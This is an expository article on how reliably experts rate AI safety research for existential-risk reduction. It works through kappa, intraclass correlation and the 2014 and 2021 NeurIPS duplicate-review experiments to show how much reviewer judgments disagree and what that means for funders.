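# Reliability of expert judgments about which AI research reduces existential risk

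## What is being rated and how agreement is measured

Expert judgment shapes much of the research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Foundations ask advisers which proposals to fund, conferences ask reviewers which papers to accept, and survey researchers ask specialists which lines of work look promising. Some of these experts judge research by whether it helps lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In the literature on measurement, a rater is any person or computer model that scores or ranks research.

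Suppose a fund can make one more grant and has two proposals. One is for interpretability research, which studies a neural network's internal computations to work out how it produces its outputs. The other is for a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Three reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 10, and interpretability wins with an average of 7.3 to the evaluation's 6.7. If one reviewer had scored interpretability two points lower, the proposals would have tied, so three other reviewers might have reversed the order. Even if ten panels in a row chose interpretability, that might not show that the fund had bought more safety.

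### Four questions behind one score

A reviewer who gives a score of 7 may be answering any of four questions. The most familiar is whether the work is good science, meaning that the methods suit the problem and the conclusions follow from the results. A competent reader can judge most of this from the document itself.

Whether a paper is classified as relevant to existential risk depends heavily on how the rater defines relevance. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, with a definition of safety centered on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller had already classed 1,882 of those papers as safety research, but only 27% of them were in Silva's safety class. Most of the gap comes from the definitions, since Roytburg and Miller's category also included robustness, uncertainty estimation and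 verification. Two careful raters can therefore agree on what a paper contains and still disagree about whether it is relevant.

Research relevant to existential risk can also increase it, so raters have to judge the direction of its effect. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe how research that improves a safety metric may also make a model more capable in general, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. For example, a model can become more truthful by becoming more honest or by becoming more accurate, and greater accuracy makes it more powerful for whatever purpose its owner has. They recommend that researchers measure both effects and aim to improve the balance between them. Some researchers object that certain long-term safety problems cannot be studied without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many other safety problems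 are open and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities anyway. Reviewers who disagree on this point can disagree about whether a project reduces or increases risk, even if they agree about its methods.

Reviewers who agree that a project would help may still disagree about how much. One who thinks the capability evaluation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one part in a thousand and another who thinks one part in a million can both tick "helpful", though their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Reviewers can also easily mistake which quantity they are being asked to rate. Hendrycks and Mazeika define the importance of a problem as the amount of risk reduced assuming substantial progress on it, and distinguish this from tractability, the progress that extra resources would be likely to bring. A reviewer rating importance may give interpretability a 9, while a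 colleague rating what this one grant will achieve gives it a 4.

Raters can keep different questions about a paper at least partly separate when a form asks them one by one. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asks for separate percentile scores on, among other things, a paper's methods and its relevance to global priorities. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, analysed 95 such evaluations of 49 papers for the main patterns in how scores varied together. The largest pattern, which accounted for 57% of the variation, was a general impression of quality that raised or lowered nearly every score together. In the second largest, which a fund would miss if it asked only for one overall score, methods and relevance to global priorities moved in opposite directions.

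### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much raters agree when they judge the same work independently. Validity is how well their ratings measure what they are meant to measure, which here is how much the work reduces existential risk.

Ratings can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. For example, five reviewers might all give a 9 to every project for making chatbots more truthful and a 4 to every other proposal. Their reliability would be perfect. But if the truthfulness projects work almost entirely by raising general accuracy, and the added capability brings dangerous systems forward by a year, then all five reviewers were wrong for the same reason, and a sixth from the same circle would have made the same mistake. Reinstein makes the general point that two evaluators' scores will track each other if both track reality, but they can also match because the evaluators share a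 prejudice or misread the paper in the same way.

Testing validity directly requires an independent measure of the truth. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that even ordinary science has no accepted gold standard for the quality of grant review, and that critics dispute the use of citation counts as a substitute. Validity is even harder to test for research on existential risk, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a paper prevented.

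Raters also seem to agree less when they have no answer key, which is the case for every question about existential risk. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), panels of language models judged machine-written reviews of scientific papers. Their verdicts correlated at about 0.9 when they only had to check whether a review had caught an error from a list of planted ones, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide, without a list, whether some other criticism pointed to a real flaw.

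### Agreement on yes-or-no labels

Suppose two raters read ten papers and mark each one as relevant to existential risk or not. The data here are invented.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rater B | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Raw agreement is the share of papers on which the answers match. They match on papers 1 to 3 and 7 to 10, so raw agreement is 7/10, or 0.70.

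Some of those matches would have happened by chance. The chance baseline is the share of papers the raters would be expected to agree on if each answered at random but kept the same overall rate of yes and no. Rater A says yes to 40% of the papers and rater B to 50%. At random, they would both say yes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the time, so the baseline is 0.50.

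Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses the agreement above that baseline as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance baseline) / (1 − chance baseline)

In this example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. Many papers describe ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "substantial", but the cut-offs are fairly arbitrary and vary between papers.

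Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. Both had said yes to 52 of those 53, and two examiners who say yes nearly every time will agree nearly every time, however poorly they judge the eyes. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the agreements split almost evenly between yes and no, raw agreement was still 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

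Existential-risk relevance is a rare label in any broad sample of AI research. Silva found that safety papers made up 0.5% of accepted papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. Two raters who assigned the safety label at random would agree on 99% of papers at the 2020 rate and 88% at the 2025 rate. Agreement of 90% on such a sample is therefore almost no evidence that the ratings are reliable.

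Some statisticians regard the low kappas as an artefact and prefer other coefficients, such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays stable when one label dominates. The choice of coefficient can reverse the conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists checked whether comments by human peer reviewers were correct, and agreed on 84.7% of them. Kappa was 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81. Both coefficients are informative, but funders usually care most about the rare cases, and for those the low kappa deserves to be taken seriously. The two eye specialists declared eight eyes unfit between them but agreed on only one. Raters can likewise agree that most machine learning papers have nothing to do with extinction but disagree about which ones do. It is therefore sensible to report agreement on the rare label separately.

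### Agreement on scores

Most funders use scores rather than labels, and for scores the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation. The underlying model is simple: each score is the sum of the work's underlying quality, as raters in general see it, and an error particular to that rater on that occasion. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much each part spreads. Then

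intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + error variance)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than between the raters. If the works differ with a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 2, the coefficient is 1/3. Erosheva and colleagues found similar values in grant review, with 0.34 for 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 0.37 for 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed.

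Several versions of the coefficient exist, and they treat harsh raters differently. If one reviewer gives three proposals 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them 4, 6 and 8, the two rank the proposals identically. A version that measures only consistency gives 1, while one that measures agreement on absolute scores gives 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the versions side by side, since a gap between them reveals systematic error. This error matters most for a fund that sends different proposals to different reviewers, because a proposal can lose by drawing a harsh one.

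Averaging helps. If a fund takes the mean of k raters and their errors are independent, the error variance shrinks to 1/k of what it was. Putting that into the ratio above gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one rating and R the reliability of the average:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the NIH figure of 0.34 and three reviewers, R = 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which matters particularly for existential risk. If all the raters share a mistaken belief, the formula counts its effect on their ratings as part of the difference between works, not as error. Averaging over more people from the same circle therefore raises R without correcting the shared mistake.

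A reliability of 0.61 still allows many wrong decisions. In *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) estimated how many follow from such coefficients. For the NIH applications, with about 18% funded and an average of 2.79 raters each, they estimated that about 40% of the funded applications were not in the true top 18%. In another scheme, with two raters, a single-rater reliability of 0.14 and funding for only 5% of applicants, the figure was 75%. These are lower bounds, because the calculation assumes the ratings are perfectly valid and counts only rater error. Under the same model, a single score with a reliability of 0.34 has a validity, or correlation with the truth, of at most 0.58 (the square root of 0.34).

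A narrow range of quality lowers the intraclass correlation, much as a rare label lowers kappa. In the earlier example, the works had a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 2, which gave a coefficient of 0.33. If a fund first screens out the weak proposals, so that the variance among the rest is only 0.25, the coefficient drops to 0.25 / 2.25, or 0.11, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. When Erosheva and colleagues dropped roughly the worst-scoring third of the NIH applications, the estimate for the remainder fell to zero. They picked the top group by the same scores they then analysed, which makes the fall steeper, but the formula implies a drop either way. They also warn that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual estimation methods can return exactly zero when the true value is higher.

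The Unjournal's figures seem to show the same effect. Reinstein uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for scores. An alpha of 0 again means agreement no better than chance. For overall assessments of 12 global health papers, whose scores clustered closely around 79 out of 100, alpha was −0.01. For five papers on economics and welfare, whose scores spread more than twice as widely, it was 0.88. With so few papers, much of this difference could be luck. The low alpha doesn't show that global health evaluators cannot judge papers, and the same caution applies to a low coefficient from an AI safety fund that sends only its best applications to reviewers.

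A famous dispute or consensus about one paper is no evidence of how reliable the raters are in general, because measuring reliability requires variation between works. If two reviewers both give an interpretability proposal an 8, they may have recognised the same merits, or they may give everything an 8, and a single proposal isn't enough to tell which. The estimate of variance between works is also undefined, because it divides by the number of works minus one, which is zero. Kappa is undefined too if both raters say yes to a single paper, since raw agreement and the chance baseline are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

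### How much direct evidence exists

There seems to be no published study in which several experts independently scored the same set of machine learning papers for how much they reduce existential risk. The available evidence comes from close analogues and a few small direct cases.

Of the four questions, scientific quality has by far the most evidence. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) reports that Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal peer review and found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. For grants, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) gives a usual range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the correlation between two reviewers. In machine learning, two experiments at the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same submissions. There is less evidence on relevance.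 *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) provides an analogue from outside the subject, in which two people rated 280 papers for relevance to a literature review and reached a kappa of 0.31. The evidence on direction and size is mainly value estimates, surveys and written disputes.

The Unjournal comes closest to a direct test, because its evaluators score methods and relevance to global priorities on the same papers. Reinstein found an alpha of 0.54 for methods and 0.34 for relevance, and alpha was higher for methods in all three versions of the statistic he computed. For papers on catastrophic and existential risk, long-term issues and forecasting, alpha was 0.22, but that figure is based on only four papers and measures agreement about their overall quality, not about the risk they might reduce. If agreement does fall as the question moves away from methods, judgments of direction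 and size should be less reliable than peer review, which is itself only modestly reliable. However, AI safety is a small field whose members read much of the same work, which could increase agreement without making anyone more accurate.

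## The 2014 NeurIPS experiment and what became of the papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (then called NIPS), tested whether its reviewers would make the same decisions twice. The reviewers were judging ordinary scientific merit, which is probably easier to agree on than whether research reduces existential risk. But a safety fund could copy the design, and the chairs later checked the scores against what happened to the papers.

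### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence randomly picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions, about 10%, to go through the whole review process twice. For these papers they split the programme committee in two, mostly at random, but moved some people by hand so that each half had experts in every area. Each half supplied its own reviewers, normally three per paper, and its own area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers' discussion and recommend a decision. The area chairs could tell when a paper was a duplicate, but Lawrence assumes that this made little difference. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166. A duplicated paper was accepted if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues kept this rule when they repeated the experiment in 2021 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

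| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9% (the chairs' 2021 write-up prints 25.0%, which doesn't match the counts). Most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and committee 2 rejected 21 of them. Committee 2 accepted 44, and committee 1 rejected 22 of them. So about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. If papers had been drawn by lot at the same acceptance rate, about three-quarters would have changed.

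For kappa, the chance baseline comes from the two acceptance rates, 25.9% and 26.5%. Two committees deciding at random would agree on 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613 of the papers. They actually agreed on 123 of 166, or 0.741, so

kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

This is about twice the average of 0.17 for journal reviewers, but the comparison favors NeurIPS because its figure is for committees of about three people, while the journal figure is for single reviewers.

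These figures are rough because they come from only 166 papers. Lawrence estimates that an independent rerun would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. An early, more pessimistic estimate came from John Langford, who wrote for Communications of the ACM that a second review would reject about 60% of accepted papers. Dividing half the disagreement rate by the 22% acceptance rate he quoted gives 59%. However, the committees accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers, and using that rate gives 50%.

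### Quality, harshness and personal opinion

The chairs also had a model of what goes into a score, which Lawrence set out during the reviewing period in *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014). Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, and the model treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the paper + offset of the reviewer + this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

Because each reviewer read about four papers and each paper had about three reviewers, a computer can separate the parts of a score. A reviewer who scores every paper lower than the other reviewers do has a negative offset. A paper that all its reviewers like has high quality. Whatever remains is treated as personal opinion. Subtracting the offset gives a calibrated score, which area chairs saw next to the original when they made decisions.

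In the 2014 data, the fitted variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for personal opinion, so harshness accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores. Correcting for it barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.544 before calibration and 0.546 after. If a fund's reviewers resemble those at NeurIPS, differences in their harshness may be a smaller problem than differences in their personal opinions.

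Once the offsets are removed, quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, of the remaining variance. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that about half of a calibrated score is objective and half subjective. "Objective" here means only that the paper's reviewers share the judgment, whether or not it is right.

### Is it really half?

The duplicated papers provide a test of that conclusion. If a single calibrated score has a reliability of 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average of three scores a reliability of (3 × 0.50) / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75, and the averages from two independent committees should correlate at about that level. The observed correlation across 166 papers was 0.55, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.65, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

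Running the formula backwards from 0.55 gives the reliability of one review:

r = 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29

This calculation uses the chairs' figures, but the chairs did not draw the same conclusion from them. Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, still took the correlation between committees as confirmation that a score is half subjective. That correlation, 0.55, is close to one half, but it describes averages of about three reviews, while the model's 0.50 describes a single review.

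The accept and reject decisions support the same conclusion. Cortes and Lawrence simulated 100,000 papers with scores that were half quality and half personal opinion, had two committees rank them, and counted how many of one committee's choices the other also made. At the duplicated papers' acceptance rate, with three reviewers per committee, those assumptions imply that the committees would share about 65% of their accepted papers. A correlation of 0.55 implies about 52%. The real committees shared 22 of the 43 or 44 papers that each accepted, or about half.

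Discussion among reviewers is one possible reason the model's estimate of agreement was so much higher than the agreement between the two committees. Lawrence fitted the model to scores dated 6 September, after authors had replied to their reviews and reviewers had been able to discuss the papers. If three reviewers persuade one another to adopt a common view, the model treats that view as the paper's quality, even if another committee would have reached a different one.

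Reviewers of the same paper do move toward each other's scores. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,870 reviews from ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. About 87% of the reviewers kept their original score. Changes by the others depended mostly on how far their scores were from their fellow reviewers' scores, and little on the authors' replies. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2024 and 2025 rounds of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. It found that the average gap between reviewers of the same paper shrank by 9–10% after the authors replied. The study had no control group of reviewers who could not see the other reviews, so some of the movement may be a common reaction to a good reply.

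A shift of that size is too small to explain the whole discrepancy. If reviewers move towards one another without changing their committee's average, discussion would have to shrink the differences between them by about 26% to turn a true correlation of 0.55 into an apparent 0.75. A 10% shrinkage would only lower the expected correlation from 0.75 to about 0.69. Discussion at NeurIPS in 2014 may have been more persuasive than at ICLR a decade later, but on this evidence it accounts for about a third of the gap. Discussion also doesn't seem to bring separate committees closer to agreement. In the 2021 repeat, Beygelzimer and colleagues found a correlation between committees of 0.575 on initial scores and 0.586 on final ones.

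Some of the extra agreement may have existed from the start, for instance if area chairs tended to pick like-minded reviewers. The correlation between calibrated scores from two reviewers on different committees would then be about 0.36 instead of 0.29. Both values are close to the average of 0.34 for journal reviewers. Reviewers agree less at some conferences. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between pairs of reviewers who scored abstracts for a 2023 conference on computational neuroscience. The correlation stayed below 0.19 after adjustments for how each reviewer used the scale.

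A safety fund would make the same mistake if it estimated reliability from scores that its advisers entered after a meeting, or from advisers who trained together. It would be measuring agreement within that group, and a second group could still rank the proposals quite differently.

Besides scoring quality, NeurIPS reviewers rated each paper's likely impact, which is closer to what such a fund wants to know. They gave a 2 to papers that might have a major impact on part of the field and a 1 to incremental ones. The two committees' average impact scores correlated at 0.27, half the figure for quality, which implies a reliability of about 0.11 for one reviewer. The two-point scale probably explains some of the drop, because it discards detail and so lowers the correlation. Still, the result fits the Unjournal's evaluations, where experts agreed less about a paper's relevance to global priorities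 than about its methods. A rating of existential-risk reduction is also a forecast of impact, but the outcome is much further removed from the paper's contents than whether other researchers will take up an idea.

### Citations seven years later

To test the validity of the scores, Cortes and Lawrence looked up in June 2021 how often the 2014 submissions had been cited, and compared the logarithm of each paper's citation count with its calibrated score. Across all the papers, higher scores went with more citations. But accepted papers had higher scores and also got publicity from a famous conference, which could have raised their citations, so the chairs examined accepted and rejected papers separately.

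Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.051, which is close to zero. The chairs traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers by searching for similar titles with the same contact author. Of these, 427 had appeared at other venues, including 72 at the conference AAAI and 15 at a later NeurIPS, while the rest existed only as preprints or as files elsewhere online. The traced papers showed a slight tendency for higher scores to go with more citations. The chairs concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

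This conclusion may be too strong, because selecting papers by score narrows the range of scores, which lowers their correlation with citations just as it lowers the intraclass correlation. This effect is called restriction of range. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter has only about half the spread (standard deviation) of the whole pool, while the bottom three-quarters keep about 73% of it. If scores correlated with later citations at 0.25 across all submissions, and equally well at every level of quality, the correlation would fall to about 0.13 among the accepted papers and 0.19 among the rejected. A sample of 414 can't reliably distinguish 0.13 from 0.05. So the reviewers' scores may have been modestly informative at every level of quality, but the range among accepted papers too narrow to show it.

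Larger samples suggest a weak relation rather than none. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found correlations between 0.085 and 0.103 for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2021, 2022 and 2023, with over 2,000 papers in each year. For ICLR the correlation was 0.148. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports much higher correlations of 0.43 among accepted ICLR papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, compared with earlier figures of 0.17 and 0.22 for ICLR 2020. If 0.43 is right, reviewers can rank good papers after all. Most of the other estimates are far lower, though, and results vary enough between samples and years that the 2014 result should not settle the question.

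Citations are a poor measure of quality because, as Hoepner and colleagues point out, a fashionable subfield or a well-known author attracts them whatever the merit of the work. But reviewers don't necessarily look more reliable on other measures. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used citation networks to estimate how far each of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers redirected later research, and found essentially no correlation with review scores. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to rank in the top tenth on that measure (10.3% against 9.5%).

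Authors seem to foresee which papers will matter better than reviewers do, which counts against the view that reviewers do as well as anyone could. At ICML, another machine learning conference, authors ranked their own submissions in 2023, and *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) shows that those rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Even among papers with similar scores, the ones that authors ranked highly later received more citations. Authors may also promote their favourite papers harder, which would inflate the result. Even so, it suggests that authors have some information about a paper's prospects that reviewers lack. Safety funders can hardly rely on applicants' rankings in the same way, since applicants have every reason to rank their own projects as vital.

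Citations have a further problem as a measure of existential risk research, because heavily cited work can increase the risk. If a fund waited seven years and then counted citations to the work it had supported, as Cortes and Lawrence did for the 2014 papers, it would learn which projects other researchers had used, but not which had reduced the risk.

### Why some inconsistency may be worth keeping

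Despite the disagreement in the experiment, the chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, warn against removing the subjective element from reviewing. Lawrence argues that consistently wrong reviewers do far more harm than inconsistently wrong ones.

Eric Price suggests in *the nips experiment* (2014) that hiding authors' names from reviewers probably makes decisions less consistent, because all reviewers can agree on a famous name. He still favours hiding them, since the lost agreement came from a bias towards established researchers.

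The benefit for unusual work depends on having more than one chance. Suppose a strange but valuable paper has a one in four chance of acceptance by any committee, and committees err independently. The chance that at least one of three committees accepts it is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If all the committees share the same blind spot, its chance is zero no matter how many times it is submitted. Rejected machine learning papers do get second chances, since 427 of those rejected in 2014 appeared at other venues, but nobody knows how many of the 427 the 2014 reviewers had misjudged.

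Disagreement between reviewers does not protect original ideas when it comes from haste. Lawrence followed the duplicated papers' scores over time and found that the correlation between committees fell as late reviews came in, and that discussion never fully restored it. The late reviews were shorter, less confident and slightly more generous. The argument for inconsistency therefore supports choosing reviewers who think differently, but it does not excuse careless reviewing.

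It also applies only partly to existential risk. AI safety has far fewer funders than machine learning has conferences, and if their advisers come from the same circle, when one funder misjudges a proposal, the next may misjudge it too. Independent errors would give good proposals a better chance, but they would do the same for harmful ones. Most bad papers that a conference accepts do little damage, because other researchers can ignore them. A project that speeds up dangerous capabilities needs only one funder to approve it by mistake. If three funders err independently and each has a one in four chance of approving it, it has a 58% chance of being funded, the same as the neglected good idea.

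## The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, selectivity and ethics flags

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014. The repeat also covered two judgments that matter more to a safety funder than ordinary acceptance decisions do. Committees selected a few papers as outstanding, much as a fund does when it can afford only a few grants. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is a judgment about harm rather than quality.

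### A bigger conference with the same disagreement

In 2014 the chairs had split the whole programme committee in half. In 2021 the programme chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, instead copied 882 randomly chosen papers and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair (who supervises the area chairs). Each paper's committee was probably slightly larger too, since *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found that papers with public NeurIPS reviews usually had four in 2021, compared with three in 2014.

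| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee 1 does not | 96 | 580 |

The committees split on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rates would have split on 35.1%, so kappa is 1 − 0.230/0.351, or 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 of 2014. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, against 0.55 in 2014. By both measures, reviewing had not become noticeably more arbitrary, although the conference had grown fivefold. Of the two committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were of papers the other committee rejected, compared with the 77% expected if papers were chosen at random.

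The 23.0% figure slightly understates how often the committees disagreed. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers, and the calculation counts these as agreements. Huang points out that without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Kappa then falls to 0.31.

Huang's main aim was to estimate the same quantity for ICLR, which publishes its reviews but has not duplicated papers in this way. The data are 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. For each year, Huang fitted a model that divides the variation in scores into differences between papers and reviewer noise, then simulated two committees for every paper. Differences between papers accounted for 38% to 58% of the variance, depending on the year, and the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of decisions.

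Those figures probably understate the disagreement. Huang checked the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and with four reviewers per paper it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure was 26.6%. ICLR's public scores date from after the discussion, so the model may attribute to quality some agreement that came from reviewers persuading each other, as the 2014 model may have done. Random variation among area chairs, which the model leaves out, could also explain the gap. The check also can't rule out reviewers being about twice as noisy as the model assumes, because the prediction still matched the experiment when Huang cut the share of variance due to quality to 20%.

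Huang found no reliable trend in disagreement over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. For committees of two, disagreement seemed to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of the rise came from a growing share of weak papers that their authors withdrew. Reviewers may have become noisier, but nine yearly figures are too few to tell.

### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

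Each committee also recommended a few papers for a full talk (an oral) or a short one (a spotlight). One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. Of the 54 picks, 48 (89%) were not picked by the other committee. Random picks would have overlapped by about one paper, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but kappa is only 0.08. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

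As a committee becomes more selective, a larger share of the papers it accepts owe their acceptance to luck. Suppose that each committee's average score for a paper is the paper's quality plus some error. Few papers are exceptional, and many more are very good. A committee that accepts a quarter of submissions can reject many clearly weaker papers with little risk of error. A committee that wants only the top 3% has to separate the exceptional papers from the larger group just below them, and a lucky draw of reviewers is enough to get one of the very good papers accepted.

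If both committees' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.586, a second committee would confirm about 51% of the first one's picks when each takes the top 23%, 30% when each takes the top 5%, and 25% when each takes the top 3%. The actual figures were 49% for acceptances and 11% for talks, so the usual amount of noise explains most of the drop. The rest may be chance, since the calculation predicts about seven shared talks and there were three. Committees may also have chosen talks partly on grounds other than the score.

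If a fund had 100 proposals and money for three, a second panel as reliable as a NeurIPS committee would choose, on average, fewer than one of the same three. Agreement could be lower if the fund asked about impact, because the 2014 committees' ratings of likely impact correlated at only 0.27. At that level, a second panel would choose about one in ten of the first panel's picks. A low acceptance rate is therefore not a sign of rigour, though applicants and donors often take it as one.

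How much this matters depends on how much the top proposals differ in value. If the best twenty are about equally valuable, the fund loses little by picking three of them more or less at random. If one of the twenty would reduce existential risk a hundred times as much as the others, the fund will probably miss it unless reviewers can see the difference. Strict selection may also lead applicants to resubmit rejected work. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (November 2026), a paper on redesigning conference review, cites earlier research that traces much of a conference's workload to resubmitted borderline papers.

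### What the disagreements were about

The chairs obtained feedback on 99 of the 203 split decisions and sorted the reasons. Some papers were borderline. On others, the committees had the same facts but valued the contribution differently. Some papers also had a flaw that only one committee had noticed.

These cases call for different responses. A split over a borderline paper is nearly harmless, because neither decision is much of a mistake. If only one committee noticed a flaw, averaging the scores would waste what it knew, so a fund should find out what the flaw is. Disagreement over value is the hardest to resolve, and probably the most common when reviewers judge existential risk.

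Even people who know a paper well can disagree about its value. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors with several submissions to NeurIPS 2021 to rank them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one paper in a pair and rejected the other, the author's ranking conflicted with that decision 34% of the time. Authors provided only about a third of the requested rankings, so the respondents may not be typical.

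Rastogi and colleagues infer that papers may not have a single true quality, and that the result undermines proposals to treat an author's own ranking as a gold standard. Another explanation is that a team's papers are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank even if a true order exists. Co-authors agreed on which of two papers was better 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, finds that independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time.

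In the 2021 experiment, when each committee accepted exactly one paper of a pair, they chose different papers only about 15% of the time (18% without the withdrawn papers). Authors disagreed with the committees about twice as often, so the similarity between 32% and 34% doesn't mean that authors judge papers as committees do. Authors may value different things than committees, or their own papers may be unusually close in quality. Either way, the co-author result suggests that longer proposals and better-informed reviewers would not remove all the disagreement about what a project is worth.

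### Safety papers beside other papers

The fund choosing between interpretability and a capability evaluation might send each proposal to specialists in that area. The averages of 7.3 and 6.7 are then comparable only if both groups use the scale the same way. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, looked for differences in how areas use the scale. They sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared acceptance rates across topics for papers with the same average score.

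ICLR accepted 53% of papers scoring about 5 in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. Xu and colleagues warn that these are extremes. In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rates between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

Chance could explain much of that gap. If two topics each had 100 papers at that score, and every paper had a 50% chance of acceptance, the topics' acceptance rates would typically differ by nearly 5 points. One of the stricter tests by Xu and colleagues gave a statistic of 180, compared with an expected average of 146 if topic made no difference. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 3% of the time. So the same score probably means somewhat different things in different areas, but the paper's title overstates the evidence.

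The cause is also unclear. Reviewers in some fields may score more harshly, or area chairs may know things about papers that the scores leave out. The 2014 method for correcting harshness would not identify the cause, because it relies on reviewers who scored the same papers. If two fields share no reviewers, harsh reviewers scoring good papers can produce the same scores as generous reviewers scoring weak ones.

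Xu and colleagues give no separate result for AI safety. A category for societal and fairness research, which ICLR used only in 2024, was among the three that did worst, but its boundaries were vague. In 2026, 32.5% of papers on fast-growing topics were accepted, compared with 24.6% of papers on declining topics, although their median scores were nearly equal. Safety is also growing fast, so its papers might have a slight advantage, but nobody seems to have checked.

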